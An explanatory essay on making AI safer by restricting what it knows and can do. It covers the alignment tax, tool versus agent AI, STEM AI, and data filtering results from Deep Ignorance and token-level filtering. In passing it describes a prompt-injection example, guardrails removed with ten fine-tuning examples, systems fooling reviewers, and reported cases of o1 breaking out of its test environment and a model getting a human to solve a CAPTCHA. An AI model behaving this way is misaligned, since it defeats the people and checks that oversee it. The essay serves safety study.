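# Making AI systems safer by limiting what they know and can do

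## What does it mean to restrict an AI system, and what is the alignment tax?

A restriction on an AI system is a deliberate limit on what the system learns, can look up, can do or will discuss. Developers and the organisations that deploy their systems impose restrictions to make harm less likely, but a system that knows less or may do less is also less useful. AI safety researchers call this kind of loss the alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with a less safe one. They coined the term to cover more than restrictions, which matters when people argue about how large the tax is.

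A hypothetical AI assistant in a hospital pharmacy answers staff questions about doses and drug interactions and prepares their orders. Its developer could remove papers on making nerve agents from its training data, which is called data filtering. The hospital could restrict its answers to a closed corpus, consisting of the hospital's drug list and a set of approved guidelines. The hospital could also give it a tool allowlist that lets it search the stockroom database and draft orders but not send email or approve purchases. The developer could build it only for pharmacy work, with no ability to write software or discuss contracts. Either of them could also block whole subjects, so that the assistant refuses any question about lethal doses, even from a nurse treating an overdose patient.

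### Where each limit acts

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the text that follows a given piece of text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of writing. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. A pretrained model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers add that tendency through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples.

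*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked competing answers from best to worst, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI tuned the language model to give answers that the second model would rank highly. This last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can train a model to refuse requests in the same way.

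A model can also use documents it never saw in training. In retrieval, a search program takes the user's question, finds matching passages and pastes them into the text that the model reads before it answers. A closed corpus limits what the search can find. It does not erase what the model learned in pretraining, so the pharmacy assistant may still answer from memory unless its makers guard against that separately. (A developer can confine the training text to approved documents too, which is a much more drastic step.)

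The model also uses tools through text. To draft an order, it writes a line in an agreed format that names the tool and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program outside the model reads the line, runs the tool and returns the result as text. An AI system that carries out tasks this way is called an agent. The outside program enforces the allowlist, so it applies no matter what the model writes.

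| Restriction | When it acts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | The developer, or anyone else able to train the model further on the missing material |
| Single field | At design, through the choice of training material and tasks | The same people; if the limit is only a written instruction, whoever can edit the instruction |
| Closed corpus | When a question arrives, at the search step | Whoever runs the document collection |
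| Tool allowlist | After the model requests an action, before anything happens | Whoever administers the program that runs the tools |
| Blocked subjects | As the question comes in, or as the answer goes out | Whoever runs the filter; for learned refusals, anyone able to train the model further |

Much therefore depends on who holds the parameters. A company that keeps them on its own servers and sells access can limit the permitted uses, watch for abuse and cut off offenders. Ouyang and colleagues list these advantages but add that this approach reduces transparency and concentrates power. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and modify it, so users can leave out all the software around it.

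Restrictions also differ in how much computing, money and skill someone needs to reverse them. Learned refusals can be very easy to undo. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites earlier work in which ten harmful training examples were enough to remove the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. One possible reason is that refusal training changes how a model responds more than what it knows. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, finds evidence compatible with this explanation in selected models but does not claim that it holds generally. Data filtering is meant to prevent a model from learning the restricted knowledge in the first place.

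### Three dangers

Restrictions can address three kinds of harm. The first is misuse, where the user wants to do harm. The second is harm the user does not want, which occurs when the system makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it, usually through prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an agent will read). The third is harm from misalignment, where the model itself has harmful aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly lists misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and adds structural risks. It proposes access restrictions, among other measures, to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would abuse them, and monitoring and access control to limit the damage if the model turns out to be misaligned.

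A limit that works against one danger can be irrelevant to another. Suppose a supplier's product leaflet contains hidden text telling the pharmacy assistant to email the patient list to an outside address. The assistant has no email tool, so the attack fails even if the model follows the instruction. The same limit would stop a model that tried to email the list without being told to. Now suppose a member of staff who means to poison a relative asks which drug is hardest to detect. The model can answer in text without using any tool, so the allowlist doesn't prevent it.

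Making a model more obedient can reduce one danger while increasing another. The InstructGPT team measured toxic language on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for respectful text, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.196, against 0.233 for GPT-3, the model it started from. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT scored 0.400, against 0.285 for GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue more generally that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think approaches without this side effect are possible in principle. Restrictions are therefore still useful even for a well-aligned model.

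### The alignment tax

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. The tax is the gap between them, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". A reader's summary beneath Christiano's post on the talk, *AI alignment landscape*, notes that the tax applies only to alignment, not to the separate job of making a system competent. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, Christiano thought people could deal with the tax either by getting others to pay it, through persuasion or coordination, or by reducing it through research.

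LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry warns that the word "tax" can mislead by suggesting only money, when developer time, computing and lost performance also count. The entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether aligned models are weaker than raw ones. They used a light intervention, placing fourteen invented conversations (about 4,600 words in all) before each question to show the model a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with this preamble, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada,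 a word-prediction test, models of all sizes did slightly worse. The paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

Recent work on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, uses a narrower definition. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) the tax compares one model before and after safety training. If J(θ₀) is its reasoning performance before and J(θ) its performance after, the change is

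Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop, and there is no tax if Δ is zero or positive. Canale adds the useful condition that the tax be measured as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. Without this condition, a method can appear to have a low tax only because it improves safety very little.

### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the team behind InstructGPT, separates three kinds of cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. (AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* divides the subject in much the same way, into performance, cost and date.)

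A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task. Leike proposes to express it as the extra computing the safer model needs during use to match the less safe one. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. By his definition it looks more like 30%, because the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway.

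A development tax is what the developer spends on making the model safer. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The final training run can account for little of that, since it took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of GPT-3's 3,640 (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second). The rest would have gone to people, data and experiments.

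Delay is the time between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release. For GPT-3, it was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do the work in three, mainly by reusing data and code, though he expected more capable models to need new methods, which would cause new delays.

How large an alignment tax developers can bear depends on what is being taxed. Leike imagines AI systems doing alignment research at 1% of the cost of developing the next model. A 1,000% tax on that research would raise it to only 11% of the model's development cost. A product competing with close rivals could not bear a tax that large.

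### An early measurement

The best-known figures for a performance tax come from InstructGPT, though they are dated, since GPT-3 is from 2020. Ouyang and colleagues compared the original GPT-3 with two fine-tuned versions on standard language tests. The scores below are for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, and higher is better.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
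|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | Yes | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | Yes | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP | No | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English translation | Yes | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| French to English translation | No | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

RLHF alone lowered the model's SQuADv2 score by a quarter and its translation score by a third, even with worked examples. To reduce these losses, the team kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text during the RLHF stage. This removed the loss on SQuADv2 with examples but barely reduced the loss on DROP without them. The tax on a single model therefore ranged from nothing to about 45%, depending on the test and how the testers posed it. At the setting the team chose, the additional text also doubled the training time, so the recovered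 performance came with a higher development cost.

InstructGPT, however, was not a restricted model. Its developers let it comply with harmful requests and left training it to refuse for later work. The figures measure the performance lost in teaching a model to follow instructions. They don't measure the effect of any of the five limits on the pharmacy assistant.

### Can the tax be negative?

InstructGPT was far better than GPT-3, the model it came from, at doing what customers wanted. Contractors preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their training improved performance on almost all the language evaluations they ran. The effect seems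 to depend on model size. According to Canale's account of that work, RLHF made models below about 10 billion parameters lose some ability but improved those with 13 and 52 billion. This is one reason some writers prefer to draw the tax as a curve, a "safety tax function", rather than quote one number.

Some alignment researchers conclude that the tax can be negative, and that the field should look for methods that make it so. They argue that companies will build more capable systems anyway, and that a safety method that also improves the product will spread without regulation or goodwill. Methods with a tax near zero have some of the same appeal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text to the pretraining data instead of removing text, reports a marginal effect on general capabilities and notes that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when the tax is low.

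RLHF teaches a model to be helpful and, in some versions, to avoid harm, so comparing the trained model with the raw one wrongly credits safety with the whole gain. A fairer baseline would be a model that is already useful. *Safety Tax* (2025) comes close to this by adding safety training to models already trained to reason. Harmful answers became rarer, but reasoning accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Training on direct refusals restored safety more effectively than training on the alternative dataset, SafeChain, but it also reduced accuracy more. The loss may not be inevitable. *SAVeR$^2$* aims to avoid it by selecting training examples more carefully and using rewards that can be checked automatically. *EvalSafetyGap* argues from the evidence that safety and usefulness should be measured together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That seems right for training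 methods, whose effect on usefulness may be positive or negative and has to be measured case by case.

The optimists' argument is harder to apply to restrictions. Training can make a model both safer and more useful because it changes how the model uses abilities it already has, whereas a restriction deliberately removes something that users may want. A closed corpus might well improve the pharmacy assistant's average answer by keeping bad sources out, but the assistant still can't answer questions that the approved documents don't cover. Leike counts such losses as a performance tax. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose cautious safeguards at launch made some legitimate uses harder.

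Such losses are also easy to miss. If developers remove toxicology from the assistant's training data and test it only on mathematics before and after, the *SAVeR²* formula may well give a tax of zero, even though the assistant would be much less useful to a poisons specialist. The practical questions about a restriction are therefore who bears the loss and whether the harm prevented outweighs it.

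## Would an advanced AI be safer if it only answered questions or knew nothing about people?

The oldest proposals for restricting AI predate today's language models and concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at almost any kind of work. Their proponents feared that such a system would pursue badly chosen goals too effectively for anyone to stop it. Some proposals would take away its ability to act, so that it could only answer questions. Others would keep it ignorant of people, so that it would be poor at deceiving them. Both limits go well beyond withholding an email tool from a pharmacy assistant, and people still disagree about how much safer either would make an AI.

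### Oracles and tools

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that does nothing in the world except answer questions. Such a system can do harm only through people who act on its answers, and sometimes they can check an answer first. A mathematical proof, for example, may be far easier to check than to find. The paper still finds that this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

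An AI that only answers questions, called an oracle, could still be dangerous, partly because its answers change what people do. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several dangers from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. As it learned more, it might change what it counts as staying inside its box. Even an oracle that worked as intended would give its owner enormous power, which the owner could misuse.

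Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, started from a different picture. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for assuming that an AGI would have goals at all. His model of a safer AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool and set out the difference from an agent as two short sets of instructions:

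- A tool calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. It then reports A to the user, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out A.

If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what it does with the result, they can have it report the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky thought they could make this separation in nearly all existing software and probably in an AGI too.

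He also anticipated some objections. He argued that a tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it and explain why, without collecting it itself. A tool could also help improve itself if its makers stopped the process after a set number of rounds and kept the result as a new tool. Some people had argued that developers would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

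### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds safe mainly because Karnofsky described it in ordinary English. To build a tool AGI, someone has to define mathematically what it means to report a plan to the user. One possible definition is to choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth. But a system that does this models the user and searches for ways to change the user's beliefs, which is close to what people feared from an agent.

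He illustrated the problem with a reader's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and close because it predicts that the patient will then despair and commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. Scoring the system on the accuracy of the user's beliefs would not rule out this answer, and scoring it only on good outcomes might lead it to tell useful lies.

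Even an honest report may be impossible to check. The only justification for a move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a search tree of billions of positions. If an AGI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users couldn't confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted. The system also couldn't score every possible action, as it does in Karnofsky's sketch. Google Maps doesn't examine every route, and harder problems require a program to invent its own shortcuts, which influence the answers it finds. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool AGI would need much the same internal machinery as an agent, and the same specialists to make it safe.

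Suppose a user asks an AI that only answers questions for the best plan that the available money, energy and staff allow. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan may well be to let the AI act, because the AI is itself one of the user's most valuable resources. To keep it from acting, the user would then have to reject the plan it ranked highest.

These arguments suggest that a tool AGI would be hard to specify, but they don't establish that it would be as dangerous as an agent, since a person who reads a plan has at least some chance of rejecting it. The danger depends largely on what the designers reward. A system scored on whether people follow its advice has an incentive to manipulate them. Scoring it instead on what would happen if they followed the advice removes that incentive, or at least greatly reduces it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) draws this distinction,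 but adds that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

### Bounded services

Drexler proposes replacing the single all-purpose AGI with a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

Drexler's main example is translation. The system receives a text, returns a translation, and the task ends. Better translation might require deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but designers who optimise for quality and efficiency would focus all the computation on the text. He argues that a system with such a short horizon has no use for self-preservation or acquiring resources, however intelligent it is. Its developers also finish it before they release it, so they can test a stable product.

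Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) restricts an AI system's tasks without restricting its knowledge. Drexler wants some services to predict what people would approve of, so that other services can check their plans against those predictions. He includes agents as one type of product among many, but thinks a self-modifying AGI agent would add little value, because customers could get the same work from services that are easier to build. He accepts that CAIS would bring its own risks, since its capabilities could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to develop.

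### Why agents might win

Gwern disagrees, arguing that customers will want results more than advice. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and would rather not do the driving. Similarly, investors want profits more than excellent advice about which share to buy in the next few microseconds.

Keeping a person in the loop also limits speed. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer takes half the time of each decision in high-frequency trading, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. The person may also contribute less as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans chose among moves the program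 suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing evenly spaced doses takes about 1,000 tests. A system that chooses each dose after seeing the last result needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining range each time. In simple cases like this one, choosing tests this way reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

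Gwern uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as one of his practical examples. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, a kind of training that suits a tool. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions missing from the human records. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

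### What happened next

On demand, Gwern was right. Companies now sell agents widely, and many people use them. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to a book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, gives the obvious reason, which is that users want them. Drexler's prediction looks weaker. Customers can buy plenty of bounded services, but the same general model often sits behind translation, programming and research, where he expected a collection of narrower systems. (A later section takes up the evidence on models built for a single field.)

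The argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Pretraining, the kind of training that suits a tool, went much further than a reader of Gwern's essay would expect. But developers then add reinforcement learning, much as DeepMind did with AlphaGo.

Karnofsky's two steps also still apply, in a sense. Without the outside program that runs its tools, a language model can only report, but that program is as easy to restore as to remove. A company that trains a capable question-answering model has already done most of the work of building an agent, even if it didn't intend to.

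Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no motivations is weaker. Gwern thought the possibility of a tool developing agent-like planning was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, turned out to be able to imitate agents. If Anyone Builds It describes two cases from OpenAI. In one, a model called o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In the other, a model devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Both models needed a means of acting that people had given them, so neither case refutes the idea of withholding such means. But the cases do suggest that a system without tools could still contain plans its makers didn't ask for, and that some of those plans might work through what it tells people.

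### An AI that knows nothing about people

That possibility is a reason to restrict what the system knows about its readers. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged AI safety researchers to work more on systems without "human models", meaning any model of how people think or what they prefer or approve of. The preference predictor that OpenAI trained on contractors' rankings for InstructGPT is one such model.

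Their central argument is that a system's work is harder to check if the system knows about people. Suppose an AGI designs a transport network for a new city and the planners who review it approve. If the system learned only about transport, their approval is good evidence that the design is sound. If it also learned what planners approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good, so their review is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

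Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say half of the candidate designs are good, and reviewers approve all the good ones. If the system knows nothing about reviewers, perhaps 10% of bad designs slip past them. The chance that an approved design is good is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

If the system has learned what reviewers like and 80% of bad designs now pass, the chance falls to about 56%. The reviewers are no worse at their job, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

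An audit could still miss flaws even if the system knew nothing about people. Developers who reject flawed designs and adjust the system until it produces one they like are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that models people, because it acts only when people run a test, while a system with a human model can exploit that model throughout its search.

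They also worry about bugs. A good model of human psychology would greatly help a system that is trying to hide its activity, break into a computer or talk its way past a guard. If programmers accidentally reversed the sign of the system's objective, it would minimise what they meant it to maximise. That would be far worse for an objective based on human preferences than for one about solving puzzles.

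The same ignorance makes the system much harder to use. People rarely state everything they care about. The planners might ask for short journeys and low costs but forget to mention that residents dislike losing their parks. An AI with a model of people could infer this, while one without it would optimise only what the planners wrote. The planners would have to specify every wish exactly, and Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that nobody knows how to automate this without modelling humans. It is also hard to describe the transport problem without revealing information about people, since the network exists to carry them, and even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about its designer.

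If people closely supervise how a system reasons and correct its mistakes, it can learn about them from the corrections. A developer who insists on strict ignorance may therefore have to give up some supervision that would have made the system safer. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their case decisive. They advise deciding early whether the system should model humans, because a human model is worth having only if it is very good.

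### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes STEM AI, a proposal to keep a system ignorant of people by training it only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger judges each proposal by four tests. The first two are outer alignment, which is whether the training objective is a good one, and inner alignment, which is whether the trained system actually pursues that objective. The other two concern competitiveness, meaning whether developers can afford to train the system and whether it then performs well enough to be worth using.

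STEM AI's main advantage is in outer alignment, because developers can reward correct work, such as a valid proof, without asking people what they like. Restricting what the system knows helps less with inner alignment. It could still acquire an unwanted goal from mathematics alone, although it would be poorly equipped to persuade anyone to help it pursue that goal. The obvious weakness is performance, because a STEM AI couldn't run a business, teach a class or settle a dispute.

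It would also be hard to separate knowledge about people from other knowledge. Scientific papers contain arguments addressed to readers, and medicine and statistics are full of facts about people. A strict developer might have to exclude nearly all ordinary prose and train on equations, measurements and simulations. Users would then have to pose their questions in a formal language too. Developers of today's language models have done the opposite by training them on human writing, which is close to the best available source for building a model of people.

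A limited system might still be worth having for a while. According to the blog version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, proposals should be competitive partly so that the resulting systems can help with later alignment research. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky similarly hopes that a "limited AI" could help work out how to achieve safety without the limits. A STEM AI could presumably help with the mathematical part of that research, but it would be little use for working out what people value.

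### Newer proposals

Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a more technical version of the older idea of an AI that does not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that current training methods can produce agents with goals that no one specified, including self-preservation. The proposed alternative has two main parts, one that generates theories that might explain the available data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to track their uncertainty, so that the system gives a probability where a chatbot might give a confident guess. Its training is supposed to reward explaining the world rather than pleasing or imitating people.

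Bengio and colleagues suggest that scientists could consult it in their research, including research on AI safety. They also suggest using it as a guardrail for an agent. It would estimate the risk that a proposed action would cause harm, and another program could block the action if that risk is too high.

The second use avoids part of Gwern's economic objection, because customers keep their agent. But it gives up the simplicity of a system that only answers questions, since the guardrail and the agent together act in the world. It is also hard to combine with ignorance of people, because a guardrail needs to know something about readers to recognise that an email would deceive them. Yudkowsky's question about how to specify an honest report also remains, although a system that reports probabilities has a clearer target than one told to be helpful.

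The Scientist AI design needs a large-scale test. In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop it, announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia, which it describes as essential for training and evaluating the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). The donation will make experiments possible, but it isn't evidence that the finished system would be safe or useful.

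In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised March 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AGI and superintelligence and proposes building other kinds of AI instead. The essay's website describes AGI as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre would still let developers build systems that lack at least one of these, such as a chess engine, which is highly intelligent at a single game, or a self-driving car, which has considerable autonomy but can only drive. He would have developers wait to build systems that combine all three until people can guarantee that they are secure.

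This rule is more permissive than a ban on agents and allows a great deal of useful AI, but autonomy is easy to add. Aguirre told the podcast network TWiT that the AI systems of the time mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", which no longer describes the agents on sale. By connecting a general and intelligent chatbot to tools, a company can move towards the forbidden combination without training a new model. The rule would therefore have to cover how people deploy a model as well as how they train it, and someone would have to decide how much of each property counts as high. A later section discusses whether companies would accept such a rule while their rivals did not.

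### Designing a drug

Suppose a team of chemists wants a drug against a bacterium that resists existing antibiotics. They could give an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, their data on known compounds and ask which new molecules to try. The oracle can rank the candidates and predict their side effects, but it can't make or test any of them. If there isn't enough data, it can only recommend an experiment for the chemists to run. When a round of laboratory work takes two weeks and the calculation takes an hour, a faster oracle would save at most an hour per round. The delay gives the chemists time to look for mistakes. They can confirm in a dish that a molecule kills the bacterium, but a rare liver injury might not appear until many patients have taken the drug.

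A STEM-only system would know the chemistry just as well, but it couldn't judge what patients will put up with. It might choose a drug that works perfectly if taken every three hours, day and night, because it doesn't know that people sleep. The chemists would have to put a number on every such consideration, and the system would ignore whatever they forgot. In return, they could be more confident that its report was not written to win them over. The restriction would not protect them from a malicious colleague who asked the same system for a poison, because the dangerous knowledge in that case is the chemistry, which the system has in full.

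An agent could do the laboratory work as well. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems connected to automated laboratories that propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. Such an agent could find a toxic dose in ten well-chosen tests overnight. It couldn't shorten a year of patient trials, and it would lose most of its speed if the chemists had to approve every step. If it misread a label on the first night, it might base a week of experiments on the error before anyone noticed. The chemists could let it test existing compounds freely but require their approval before it makes a new one. That would keep much of the speed while ensuring that a person reviews the riskiest step first.

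## What happens when dangerous subjects are left out of a language model's training data?

Data filtering is roughly the reverse of STEM AI, since it removes a dangerous subject from the training data and keeps the rest. The pharmacy assistant could have been trained on a wide range of texts about medicines, patients and dosing errors, but no papers on making nerve agents.

The method appeals most to developers of open-weight models, because a user who removes the filters and refusals still can't access knowledge that the model never acquired. But the user can get around the restriction by training the model on the missing subject, which takes little computing power, or by giving it a document that covers the subject, which is even easier.

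### Deep Ignorance

Most open studies of filtering have used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used models with up to 6.9 billion. They wanted a model ignorant of biological threats, but as a proxy they used facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are harmless in themselves but close to what an attacker would need. The public multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio measures this knowledge.

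Their filter had two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program searched for those terms in every document of the training data. About 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and stayed in the data. Keyword matching takes little computing, but it can flag harmless documents, such as an article on kitchen hygiene that mentions pathogens. In the second stage, a classifier, a small system that sorts text into categories, scored each flagged document as a whole, and the filter discarded those that scored above a set threshold. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

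The team then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). The first phase of training used 500 billion tokens of general text, and the second used 50 billion that included more instructional and specialised material. For the strictest model, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword list caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. For another model, the team did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, which lowered the share discarded in that phase to 4.96%. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount.

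A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that shows no options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text.

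The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. This is about as close to a zero alignment tax as any restriction has come, but the tests could hardly have detected the most likely loss, which is knowledge of harmless biology. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, and an 8% cut must have taken out a good deal of this knowledge, which a virologist might notice. The models were also weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of WMDP-Bio, and none of them had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

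### Removing words instead of documents

Even a good classifier discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. At those rates, it would discard about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones.

One problem is that a single document can mix harmless and dangerous material. A long article on farming may contain one paragraph about an animal virus, so the developer must either lose the farming material or let the model learn about the virus. Models can also learn from small fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

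In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their classifier labels each token in context, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program. They tried two ways of handling flagged tokens. In one, the tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces the tokens, so they never reach the model.

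Rathi and Radford chose to remove medicine because their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to show any dangerous ability, filtered or not. A small model can learn some medicine, and existing exams can test it. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which they wanted to preserve. They trained models with between 3% and 50% of all tokens removed. Among models that did equally badly on medicine, those trained with filtered tokens kept more biology than those trained with filtered documents.

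In the largest models, token filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance. Performance fell slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that an ordinary model could predict medical text as well as the filtered model with 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. The slowdown grew with model size, mainly because larger unfiltered models learn so much more medicine.

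The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model has learned. The effort needed to teach the model medicine afterward is a separate measurement, which gives much smaller numbers.

A model may still answer questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Models trained on data with medical content filtered out often gave nonsensical answers to common health questions, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Such answers would be dangerous in a hospital, so a developer would want the model to refuse instead. Rathi and Radford found that this was easier to achieve after token filtering. When they trained models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

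The proposed explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. If so, it should struggle to distinguish topics within the missing subject. The filtered models were indeed worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. A developer who filters out both topics can't easily have the model refuse questions about one and attempt questions about the other.

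### The cost of reversal

Giving a restricted model back what it lost takes computing power, money and skill. Undoing learned refusals can take almost none of these, and O'Brien and colleagues note that even methods designed to withstand tampering have consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training (a step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters).

The team's filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own documents with no harmful intent. When the team imitated this with ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge.

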